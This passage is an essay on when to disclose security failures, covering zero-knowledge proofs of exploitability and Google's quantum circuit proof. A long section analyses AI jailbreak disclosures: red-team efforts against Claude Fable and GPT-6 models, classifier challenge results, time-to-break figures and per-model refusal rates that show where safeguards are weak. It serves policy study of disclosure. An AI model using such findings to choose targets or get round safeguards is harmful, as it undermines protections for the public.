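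Withdrawn fingerprints stay in the ledger so that a finder can't commit to hundreds of guesses and delete the wrong ones. The dates are less reliable because Anthropic takes them from its own records, and they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. An outsider can be sure only that a fingerprint existed by the time somebody else saved a copy.

### Showing the method to someone else

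A finder can also let a trusted outsider check the method in private. Anthropic engaged six security firms to reproduce its models' findings. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. This is much stronger evidence than the 198 reviews in April. The firms also checked the severity ratings. Of 302 flaws that Claude had rated critical, they gave 170 the same rating and lowered the rest.

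But Anthropic chose the firms and publishes the totals itself. It also sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without this check, and warns that some may be false alarms. A government agency may be more convincing, as the NSA was when it backed up the encryption rumours of December 2026, but outsiders still have to trust its competence and motives.

A statement that experts have confirmed a flaw can omit all technical detail. But the experts then know the method, and confidential details can leak, as they did for the DNS and CUPS flaws.

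### Proving a flaw without showing it to anyone

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. The prover runs it on 2 and 3 and produces a proof that the program ran correctly and gave 5. The verifier can check the proof but can't tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

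That proof is useless, because anybody can think of two numbers that add up to 5. Proofs of this kind are useful when the secret input is hard to find. For a software flaw, the statement might be that the prover knows an image file that makes a particular program write outside the memory set aside for it. The prover and verifier can turn this statement into mathematics as follows.

1. The prover runs the program on the secret file, using a simple simulated processor, and records the processor's state after every step.
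2. The two sides agree on rules that any honest record must obey. Each state must follow from the one before, and reading from memory must return whatever the program last stored there.
3. They add a rule that at least one step must contain the forbidden write.
4. They translate the rules into a very large set of equations. The equations are public, but the file and the record stay secret.
5. The prover commits to every value in the record, much as the router researcher committed to a page. The verifier then makes random checks on disguised combinations of those values. A prover whose record broke even one rule would almost certainly fail.

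Every step of the program adds equations, so proving a long run takes a lot of computation. According to *Cheesecloth*, researchers had tested one earlier system on snippets of up to 50 lines of code. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, proved that they could exploit programs without needing the source code. They tested their system on hacking exercises for a small processor, the MSP430, with runs of up to about 51,000 cycles.

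*Cheesecloth* extended the technique to widely used programs:

| Program | What it does | Size (instructions) | Steps proved | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | Converts images for a games console | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2 min 42 s | 416 MB |
| FFmpeg | Processes video | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 10 min | 10 GB |
| OpenSSL | Encrypts web traffic | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 23 h 41 min | 203 GB |

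These times come from a machine with 128 processor cores. (For OpenSSL, the paper's text gives a longer time of about 37 hours.)

The OpenSSL flaw in the table was Heartbleed, which had been public for years, so the proof was only a demonstration. But it shows what such a proof would have given away in 2014. The statement reveals the version of OpenSSL, that it leaks one user's data to another, a maximum number of steps, and that the program moves the data only by simple copying. It doesn't reveal that the attack uses "heartbeat" messages, which computers send to check that a connection is still alive.

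An attacker would therefore know the product and the kind of flaw, which is the third step on the six-step scale. In BountyBench, knowing a flaw's category roughly doubled what the AI agents would have earned. A prover could use a vaguer statement, but it would be less useful to defenders, who need to know what they could lose. The most efficient proofs can also leak more, because tailoring the equations to one particular run makes the equations smaller but can reveal a lot about the secret input.

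### Google's hidden circuit

On 31 March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a new result about quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built, could break this cryptography by running an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could break a Bitcoin key in about nine minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits needed were nearly 20 times as high.

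They published the estimate because people who think an attack is far off may delay replacing their encryption. But they withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations that let the attack use so few computing resources. They also worried that an estimate without evidence would look unscientific, and that unfounded claims could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

The proof covers the most expensive part of the attack, which is adding two points on the curve. For one of Google's two circuits, the statement is that Google has a circuit with a given fingerprint that

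- uses at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes;
- adds points correctly on all of 9,024 test inputs.

The fingerprint stops Google from substituting another circuit later. A formula generates the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply pick easy ones. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions are wrong.

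Anyone can work out the cost of the whole attack from there. It needs 28 additions, each with a further 3 × 2¹⁶ gates for looking up points in a table, so the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates,

which is within Google's published limit of 90 million.

In Cheesecloth, the verifier must take part in the proof, but Google's proof is a file that anyone can check. On 2 April Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum technology consultancy, wrote on a cryptographers' mailing list that this was arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim (Ivezic (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*).

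Two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a false proof that passed Google's check, for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and supposedly no Toffoli gates. The company had found bugs in the program that Google used to test circuits. One let a circuit perform Toffoli operations without the program counting them. Another let a circuit erase information in a way that a real quantum circuit can't. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. But people who accept such a proof are trusting software instead of experts. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the program.

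### How long the circuit stayed secret

Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof revealed two features of their design, but said neither would surprise a specialist because recent work on the problem had both. The proof also revealed what circuit size was achievable.

Two months later, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits of about the same size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Craig Gidney, who had found Google's method about a year earlier, congratulated him the same day in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). Gidney explained that his team had already published the key idea in a paper about a different quantum algorithm, which also depends on efficient multiplication. The team knew this and had not expected the secret to last the year.

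| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | about 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | about 1.9 million |

Gidney now thinks Google should have published the circuits. He argues that refusing to share a solution attracts attention, and that in a field as small as quantum computing this could easily multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. He also thinks that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough for someone to find it. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Finally, criminals and spies can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the method.

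The timing gives Gidney some support. According to Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, the paper with the key idea came out in October 2025. Nobody published a matching circuit in the five months before Google's announcement. Two months after the announcement, Schrottenloher published one. Something similar happened with Infineon's weak keys, where a revealing paper led to no published attack until the people who found the flaw announced that the keys were broken.

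But Schrottenloher was already an expert on this problem and had recently helped design a circuit with a record-low number of qubits. A Chinese team was also working on it and published its own improvements within days of Google's announcement. Schrottenloher might have reached the same result that summer without the announcement. He also knew what size of circuit to aim for and could read the Google team's earlier papers, so his success doesn't show what he could have done with the news alone.

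Gidney said Google's paper had also led directly to a public contest on the problem, which was then being set up. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents competed to shrink the circuit. A program checked each entry, and everyone could build on the best ones. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates. By 26 July the best score was less than half of Google's. The contest set a slightly easier task, but a version of the circuit adapted to the full attack used 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, fewer of both than either of Google's circuits.

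By then the contestants could read Schrottenloher's design and others, so they hardly needed clues from Google's proof. Google's figures mainly gave them a target. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) also compares its circuits with Google's, and points out that Google published only upper limits, so the real circuits could be smaller. A finder who publishes only upper limits can round them up, which gives rivals a less exact target but also makes the warning to defenders less exact.

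### Convincing defenders without encouraging attackers

A public proof convinces attackers as well as defenders. In the search model's example, a search is worthwhile only if p, the probability that a bypass exists, is above 0.25. Suppose specialists put p at 0.05 before an unknown researcher claims to have a bypass. If such researchers are five times as likely to make this claim when a bypass exists as when it doesn't, then by Bayes' rule the claim raises p to about 0.21, and searching still isn't worthwhile. A valid proof would raise p almost to 1, and all ten teams would start searching.

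If the claim came from a laboratory with an excellent record, the ratio might be fifty instead of five. The claim alone would then raise p to 0.72, and the teams would start without a proof. Proof therefore encourages attackers most when it comes from someone they would not otherwise have believed.

Defenders have a threshold too. Suppose replacing a safeguard costs £1 million and would prevent £2 million of damage if a bypass exists. The owners should replace it only if p, the probability that a bypass exists, is above 0.5. A claim that leaves everyone at 0.4 is then worse than silence or proof, because attackers start searching while the owners wait. Proof would lead the owners to replace the safeguard, and the attackers would be searching anyway. As AI makes searching easier, attackers will start at lower values of p, so this situation should become more common and the case for proof stronger.

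Google's proof probably added little to the harm done by the estimate itself. Babbush and colleagues wanted to convince the cryptocurrency community, which they describe as historically sceptical. Schrottenloher and other specialists knew the team's earlier work on breaking RSA and would probably have believed its figures without a proof.

A finder can also prove a flaw to one person at a time. The protocol that Cheesecloth used convinces only the verifier who takes part, because that verifier could have faked a recording of the exchange. A finder could use it to convince a hospital that its software is unsafe, and the hospital could not use the proof to convince anyone else. For a program like OpenSSL, such a proof would have taken about a day in 2023. The software's maker would still need the details to repair the flaw, and Trail of Bits warns that a zero-knowledge proof is no substitute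 for publishing them eventually.

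## What do AI developers publish when their safeguards fail, and does it help attackers?

When an AI model's safeguards fail, the company that announces the failure can often repair it. A jailbreak is a way of bypassing these safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, each of which makes a model answer a wide range of requests it should refuse.

Most people use the leading models over the internet, so a developer can change the safeguards for everyone at once, without users installing anything. Attackers can't compare the code before and after a repair, as they could with WordPress. They can only try old methods and see which have stopped working. A developer can therefore often fix a failure before announcing it, so the announcement describes a bypass that no longer works.

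Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. Nobody can patch a weakness in them because the developer no longer hosts them, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a review of two years of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Two system cards from September 2026

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the long safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in early September 2026.

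Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 names outside organisations that attacked the model's safeguards against hacking requests. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the records and concluded that one was work its policy allows. Of the other ten, six produced no working attack and four did, though not with Fable 5.1 alone. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 200 harmful or sensitive queries and got useful information for two.

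Anthropic adds that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is powerful, universal and easy for attackers to obtain. A universal jailbreak known only to one trusted tester might therefore get a lower rating, in which case Anthropic's statement would not rule it out.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the first model that OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for hacking ability. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. It searched for jailbreaks itself and found new ones that got Astra to help develop attacks, though it doesn't say how many. It then added mitigations. Four unnamed outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which covered how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and whether the jailbroken model still performed well.

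OpenAI calls this part of the card a public summary of an internal report and says it left out details that could help attackers. It also withheld the scenarios it uses to plan against biological weapons because they "may pose information hazards" (Bostrom's term), and showed them only to selected outsiders.

Readers of Anthropic's card learn who tried to break the model and roughly how hard they tried. OpenAI reports in its card that its own searches succeeded. That is more useful to someone deciding whether to search, although OpenAI had advantages that an outsider lacks.

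Both companies have also published shorter accounts. In a post about its work with British and American government testers, Anthropic disclosed that the testers had found universal jailbreaks, and it described the kinds of weakness involved. The post is at the third step of the six-step scale from silence to full publication. Anthropic wrote that it was still using one of these jailbreaks to improve its safeguards, so it may not have finished fixing the weakness. OpenAI disclosed less, writing that its automated testing had found universal jailbreaks and that it had improved GPT-5.6's protection against them.

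Safeguards can also fail without an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on 14 August 2026. The gap had ended in April, so attackers couldn't exploit it after the disclosure. If Anthropic had announced the gap during those months, contractors could have learned that the filters weren't checking their chats.

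The evaluation group METR followed a similar practice in October 2026, when its reviews reported weaknesses in AI companies' safeguards and withheld some examples.

### What the rules let companies leave out

Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both date from 2025 and call for companies to publish safety documents with some details omitted.

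The California act lets a developer redact these documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Companies that sign the European code give full reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. They publish summaries if the public needs that information to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information. Under either set of rules, a company can disclose that a safeguard failed and withhold the method used to defeat it.

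Describing a redaction can alert an attacker that there is something worth hiding, a risk Bostrom warned about for visible secrecy in general. The California act allows for this by requiring developers to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for it permits.

Companies also redact text for reasons unrelated to attackers. In footnotes to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic attributed some redactions to "intellectual property protection." According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's updated safety policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports.

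### Who gets the details in private

Much of the reporting never reaches the public. UK AISI mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies until it published its first Trends Report in December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The companies give these testers far more access than an attacker would have. OpenAI let the institute's staff use models with some guardrails removed and unreleased versions of its safeguards. The staff could also read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor for it, and switch off some protections to test the others separately. A tester with this access may find a jailbreak that outsiders would need much longer to find, so the tester's success is weaker evidence than an outsider's that an attacker would succeed.

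Anthropic promised to share more after a dispute with the US government in June 2026 over its model Claude Fable 5, which centred on a bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards built in response. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

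Independent researchers can report jailbreaks too. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it paid substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks. In the summer of 2026, it opened a separate programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. A reward gives the finder a reason to tell the developer instead of posting or selling the method.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also treats secrecy as a form of protection. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and its discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker can obtain it. A public method gets the highest discoverability score, while a method gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

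But a confidential method may not stay secret for long if another expert could work it out in a day. Anthropic covers the worst cases by giving full marks to methods so easy to find that they might as well be public. Many other methods are neither obvious nor the product of months of work. Their score should depend on the rediscovery rate and on whether news that they exist would lead more people to look for them.

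### How long it takes to break a model

The most detailed public figures on attackers' effort come from tests of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that an AI model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

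Anthropic then reported two tests with people. In the first, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The second test was a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a combined total of about 3,700 hours, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

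The two results don't show that the prototype was harder to break. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours on average, there is a 44% chance that 3,000 hours of searching will turn up nothing. The two tests also used different questions.

All four successes in the demonstration came on the sixth and seventh days. If success had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of this would be about 0.7%, so something made success more likely towards the end. News of the first success could have encouraged the others, which is the effect a bare announcement might have. But participants had also had days to learn how the filters behaved, and Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. Anthropic doesn't say whether the later winners knew that someone had already succeeded.

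UK AISI has published much shorter times. Its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested by the end of 2025, and these worked about as well as asking a similar model with no safeguards. For one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known weakness and use it to get answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the institute needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new method. It doesn't name either model, and it expects a novice would take far longer.

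That trend doesn't apply to every model or subject. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. The institute often found it much easier to get forbidden answers on subjects other than biology, even from the same model. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and the institute thinks how well a model resists depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into its defences.

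The institute's run of successes seems to have stopped, at least for a while, with Fable 5. Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* listed the institute among testers who had together spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak for hacking tasks.

| Model | Who searched | Effort | Universal jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
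| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prototype filters | 183 people | More than 3,000 hours | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, public demonstration | 339 people | About 3,700 hours | One |
| Unnamed model | Government expert | 10 minutes | Yes, from a known weakness |
| Unnamed model, six months later | Government experts | More than 7 hours | Yes, a new one |
| Claude Fable 5 | Governments, companies and Anthropic | Thousands of hours | None by 30 June 2026 |
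| Claude Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated search | More than 200,000 GPU-hours | New jailbreaks, number not given |

These figures measure different things. The 3,700 hours are the total for a crowd whose members spent about 11 hours each, while the seven hours are the work of professional specialists. Participants in the demonstration had an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was detailed enough. Real attackers have no such grader and can often check an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the week, whereas it would normally respond to the attacks it saw.

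OpenAI's figure is in hours of computing on A100s, a type of AI chip. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, 200,000 hours would cost $300,000. The true cost was higher, because the figure covers only part of the search and leaves out the computing that the attacking models used. OpenAI's search also had access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules behind its safeguards, so an outsider with the same budget would probably find less.

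### Why another failure may not be news

Attackers already have good reason to believe that a jailbreak exists before anyone announces one. The UK government has said publicly that every system its institute tested could be bypassed in some way. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model like Astra, and Anthropic expected testers to find one for Fable 5 eventually.

Old methods also keep working on new models. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, tries its whole catalogue on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of these jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The count of 11 is a minimum because the testing ended early. 0DIN sells tools for testing models, so it has an interest in showing that such tests find something. Hall doesn't say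 what the 11 jailbreaks got the model to do, or that any was universal, so the count is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

An attacker who is already 99% sure that a model can be jailbroken gains about 0.014 bits of information from hearing that it can. By this measure, one more report that an AI model was jailbroken, with no details of how, is almost useless to an attacker.

But that argument concerns only whether a jailbreak exists. Attackers don't know how much work it takes to find one, which depends on r in the search model.

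Published figures on jailbreaking effort can help attackers or deter them, depending on how high the figures are. Suppose an attacker would pay for up to 100 hours of expert work to get a universal jailbreak. If the search is likely to take 1,000 hours, it isn't worth starting, even if the attacker is sure that a jailbreak exists. Learning that an expert needed only seven hours for a similar model would change that decision. A figure of 3,700 hours might instead persuade the attacker to give up.

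The institute reduced the risk by not naming the models. This protects a model that took seven hours to break better than one that took 10 minutes, because an expert could try ten leading models for 10 minutes each in under two hours. Customers who want to avoid the weak model can't identify it from the report either.

Many attackers can also use an open-weight model instead. The institute notes that anyone can cheaply remove the trained refusals from such a model, and cites outside estimates from 2025 that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An attacker who can make do with an open-weight model doesn't need to break a guarded one. A jailbreak is more useful to someone who needs abilities that only the newest models have, so news about those models' safeguards matters most.

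### When a model has a reputation for being unbroken

A report that testers failed to break a model's safeguards is more informative if many people tried. Suppose an attacker thinks a new model's safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong. Testers need an average of 500 hours to find a universal jailbreak if the safeguards are weak, and 50,000 if they are strong. The developer announces that testers have found nothing in 3,000 hours. This would be very surprising if the safeguards were weak, so by Bayes' rule the attacker's estimate of the probability that they are weak falls from 50% to about 0.3%.

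If somebody then breaks the model within the next 100 hours of testing, the estimate rises to about 19%, more than 70 times what it was. The attacker knew all along that a jailbreak existed in both cases, so the news changed only their view of how long a search would take. Advertising thousands of hours without a success discourages attackers, but it also makes the first success more informative.

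The release of Fable 5 came close to testing whether announcing a safeguard's failure helps attackers. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken them shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone.

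The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Hall blames the hacker's viral jailbreak for the order, but Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of the report by Amazon's researchers. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable, because the company had spent two weeks working through that report with officials before giving it.

The public now knew that the government believed someone had bypassed the safeguards of the most heavily tested model on the market. But nobody outside could use the news against Fable 5, because the model was offline for nearly three weeks. When it returned on 1 July, it had a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Few owners of other safeguards can take a system offline while they fix it. Estonia couldn't take back its identity cards while it worked on a replacement,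 and most companies can't go without encryption for three weeks.

Anthropic revealed more about the method than the government did. It thought the finding was minor, and to show this it described in general terms what the researchers had asked the model to do and what they got. It also reported that many weaker models could find the same software flaws. The card for Fable 5.1 contains a similar account of Trajectory Labs' candidate breaks. A developer that wants to play down a reported failure has a reason to describe it, and each description gives attackers a hint. In June, at least, the model was already offline when Anthropic published its description.

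On 1 September, two months after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic still had no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for it, despite the publicity. This counts slightly against the idea that news of a failure soon leads to worse ones. But Amazon's method had unlocked only routine defensive work, so the news gave attackers little reason to think they could find a universal jailbreak. A criminal who did find one would also have kept it quiet.

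### Reports that name the weak part

Reporting where a model is weak is likely to help attackers more than reporting only that it failed. OpenAI publishes refusal rates by model and subject. In one test, other AI models wrote the jailbreak prompts, and many of the prompts were designed to beat OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model, refused 73.8%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of those biology prompts but 59% of the prompts about hacking.

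OpenAI ran this test without the filters that surround the models in normal use, so the figures don't show how often an attacker would succeed. But they could help an attacker guess which model to try first. They also show that in biology, GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on its filters for protection against attacks like these. An attacker could learn the same thing by experimenting, but might lose an account, because OpenAI can restrict or ban users who keep asking for forbidden help.

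Repairing a weakness before publishing it protects only the developer's own model. Other companies' models may still have the same weakness. The 10-minute jailbreak in the institute's report came from a weakness that was already public, and 0DIN's catalogue shows how many old methods still work on models released later. Anthropic's description of the kinds of weakness that government testers found in its filters may therefore be most useful against a competitor that built similar filters and tested them less.

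It is unknown how much such descriptions help attackers. In the experiments with software flaws, short descriptions raised an AI agent's success rate less than threefold. Jailbreaks may be different, because someone who knows the general kind of weakness can test an idea against a chatbot in seconds. But the developer can see those tests too, and attackers may lose the time they saved on finding ideas if their accounts are banned.

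### Counting duplicates and attempts

The rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, meaning how often two people find the same method separately, would show how long secrecy delays attackers. The organisations that run reward programmes could calculate it from their own records, as Bugcrowd did for software. It can't be calculated from 0DIN's figures, which measure how often a known method works on a new model.

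Deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same is harder than deciding whether two software flaws are. A software flaw has a location in the code, but two people can exploit the same weakness in a model with prompts that have almost no words in common. One practical rule would be to treat two jailbreaks as the same if a repair designed for one also stops the other. Anthropic could have applied this rule in July by testing every earlier report about Fable 5 against the filter it had built to block Amazon's method. A filter that blocks too much would make unrelated jailbreaks look like duplicates, so the test would also need to check that the filter lets harmless requests through.

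Developers are also well placed to see whether an announcement leads more people to attempt jailbreaks. Their filters flag suspicious requests, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that it paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. With these records, it could compare the number of attempts in the week before an announcement and the week after. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 episode doesn't include such a comparison.

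The suspension would make that episode hard to use anyway, because nobody could attack an offline model. A better case would be a report about a model that stays available, with another model from the same company as a control. Many of the extra attempts after the report would come from journalists, researchers and curious customers. To find the rest, the company could look for accounts that first triggered its filters after the news and kept trying for weeks. It could then check how many of them got further than people who had started earlier.

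## When is it better to announce a failure than to stay silent?

Announcing a failure can draw attackers to it, but silence also harms people who would have protected themselves if they had known. That harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify those people.

### What silence costs

The most obvious drawback of silence is that defenders don't act. This matters, according to a London School of Economics blog post, because repairing every affected system can take a long time and some attackers may already have found the flaw. After finding the weaknesses they announced in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move to post-quantum cryptography forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, which gives a rough idea of how much time knowing about a failure can save. Companies that know only that something is wrong will probably hurry less than these two,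 which know exactly what the problem is.

While a failure goes unannounced, people keep buying and building things that depend on the broken safeguard, and they will have to replace them all later. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method of generating random numbers for encryption keys that the NSA promoted and NIST made a standard. In 2007, researchers at Microsoft warned that whoever chose its constants might be able to predict its output. The NSA kept supporting it. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, later admitted that the agency should have stopped "immediately after security researchers discovered the potential for a trapdoor", as quoted by Techdirt.

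Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the method. According to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, a post on a blog at Columbia University, someone who asked in 2004 where the constants came from learned only that the NSA had said not to talk about it.

Silence favours attackers who already know about a failure. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, points out that an attacker who hides a discovery can exploit it whenever they like. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Helps Bad Guys* adds that at first only a few skilled attackers can profit from a new technique. Once more people understand it, someone releases tools that anyone can use. The total damage rises, but the skilled attackers face more competition and earn less. Announcing only that a safeguard failed doesn't give anyone tools, and it can end the skilled attackers' advantage if defenders respond by replacing the safeguard.

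Staying silent also doesn't guarantee that nobody will guess. Flerov inferred that the Americans had a bomb project when certain physics papers stopped appearing. Software makers have a different problem, because they have to release their fixes where everyone can see them. PentesterLab (2026) describes how maintainers used to disguise security fixes with renamed variables, reformatted code and bland descriptions. This gave defenders some time, since few people would read thousands of changed lines to find the one that mattered. An AI model will read them all, so disguising a fix should now give defenders much less time.

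People can infer bad news from the preparations for a statement. In late November 2026, respected cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assessed Anthropic's lattice results. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, recalls that the group's website went up before its findings, listing the members and promising a statement. People took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe, though the group found no practical break in any standard in use.

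### When does disclosure help security?

Experts have long disagreed about secrecy. Computer scientists like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan says that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain when each is right. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, presented the work to a mailing list devoted to publishing software flaws, and Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it. The answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers, by revealing something they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by alerting them or showing them what to repair. Swire named the four combinations:

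| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire notes that nobody expects a military base to reveal where its booby traps are. A software developer, however, has to reveal a good deal about a program before other people will trust it and know how to run it.

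A hidden trap works well against the first intruder, but secrecy is much less effective when attackers can easily make repeated attempts and learn from each one, as they can with firewalls, mass-market software and ciphers. Swire's model includes a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack, though *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) notes that the model ranks its variables only as high or low.

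The case for announcing a failure is also stronger when defenders can't communicate privately. An army can privately tell its units about a weakness and order them to fix it. But the users of a popular program are mostly strangers to each other, so nobody can warn them all without warning attackers too.

Swire was mainly concerned with revealing how a system works or where it is weak. Announcing only that a safeguard failed reveals less, so it helps both attackers and defenders less. Defenders need the missing details much more if they have to repair the safeguard themselves than if they can stop using it. A bank, for example, can abandon a cipher without knowing how anyone broke it.

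Swire said that supporters of openness often assume attackers already know everything relevant, and compared this to the strong theory of efficient markets, in which prices reflect even secret information. A reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog made a weaker claim, that attackers already know enough. This fits Ablon's point that when flaws are plentiful, an attacker who has one way into a program gains little from hearing about another.

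Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. Publishing helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have obtained it anyway. It most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Announcing that a safeguard failed, without revealing the method, helps a more capable group who could discover the method but wouldn't otherwise have tried. This group is smaller, but it includes governments.

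Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew of the danger, whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to get everybody to adopt it. Software flaws usually have a good defence that is easy to spread. A maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw on their own. Publishing the flaw, at least once the maker has had time to fix it, therefore tends to help defenders more than attackers.

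Other hazards are much slower to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Disclosure helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research often has the same problem as locks. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a voice they recognize.

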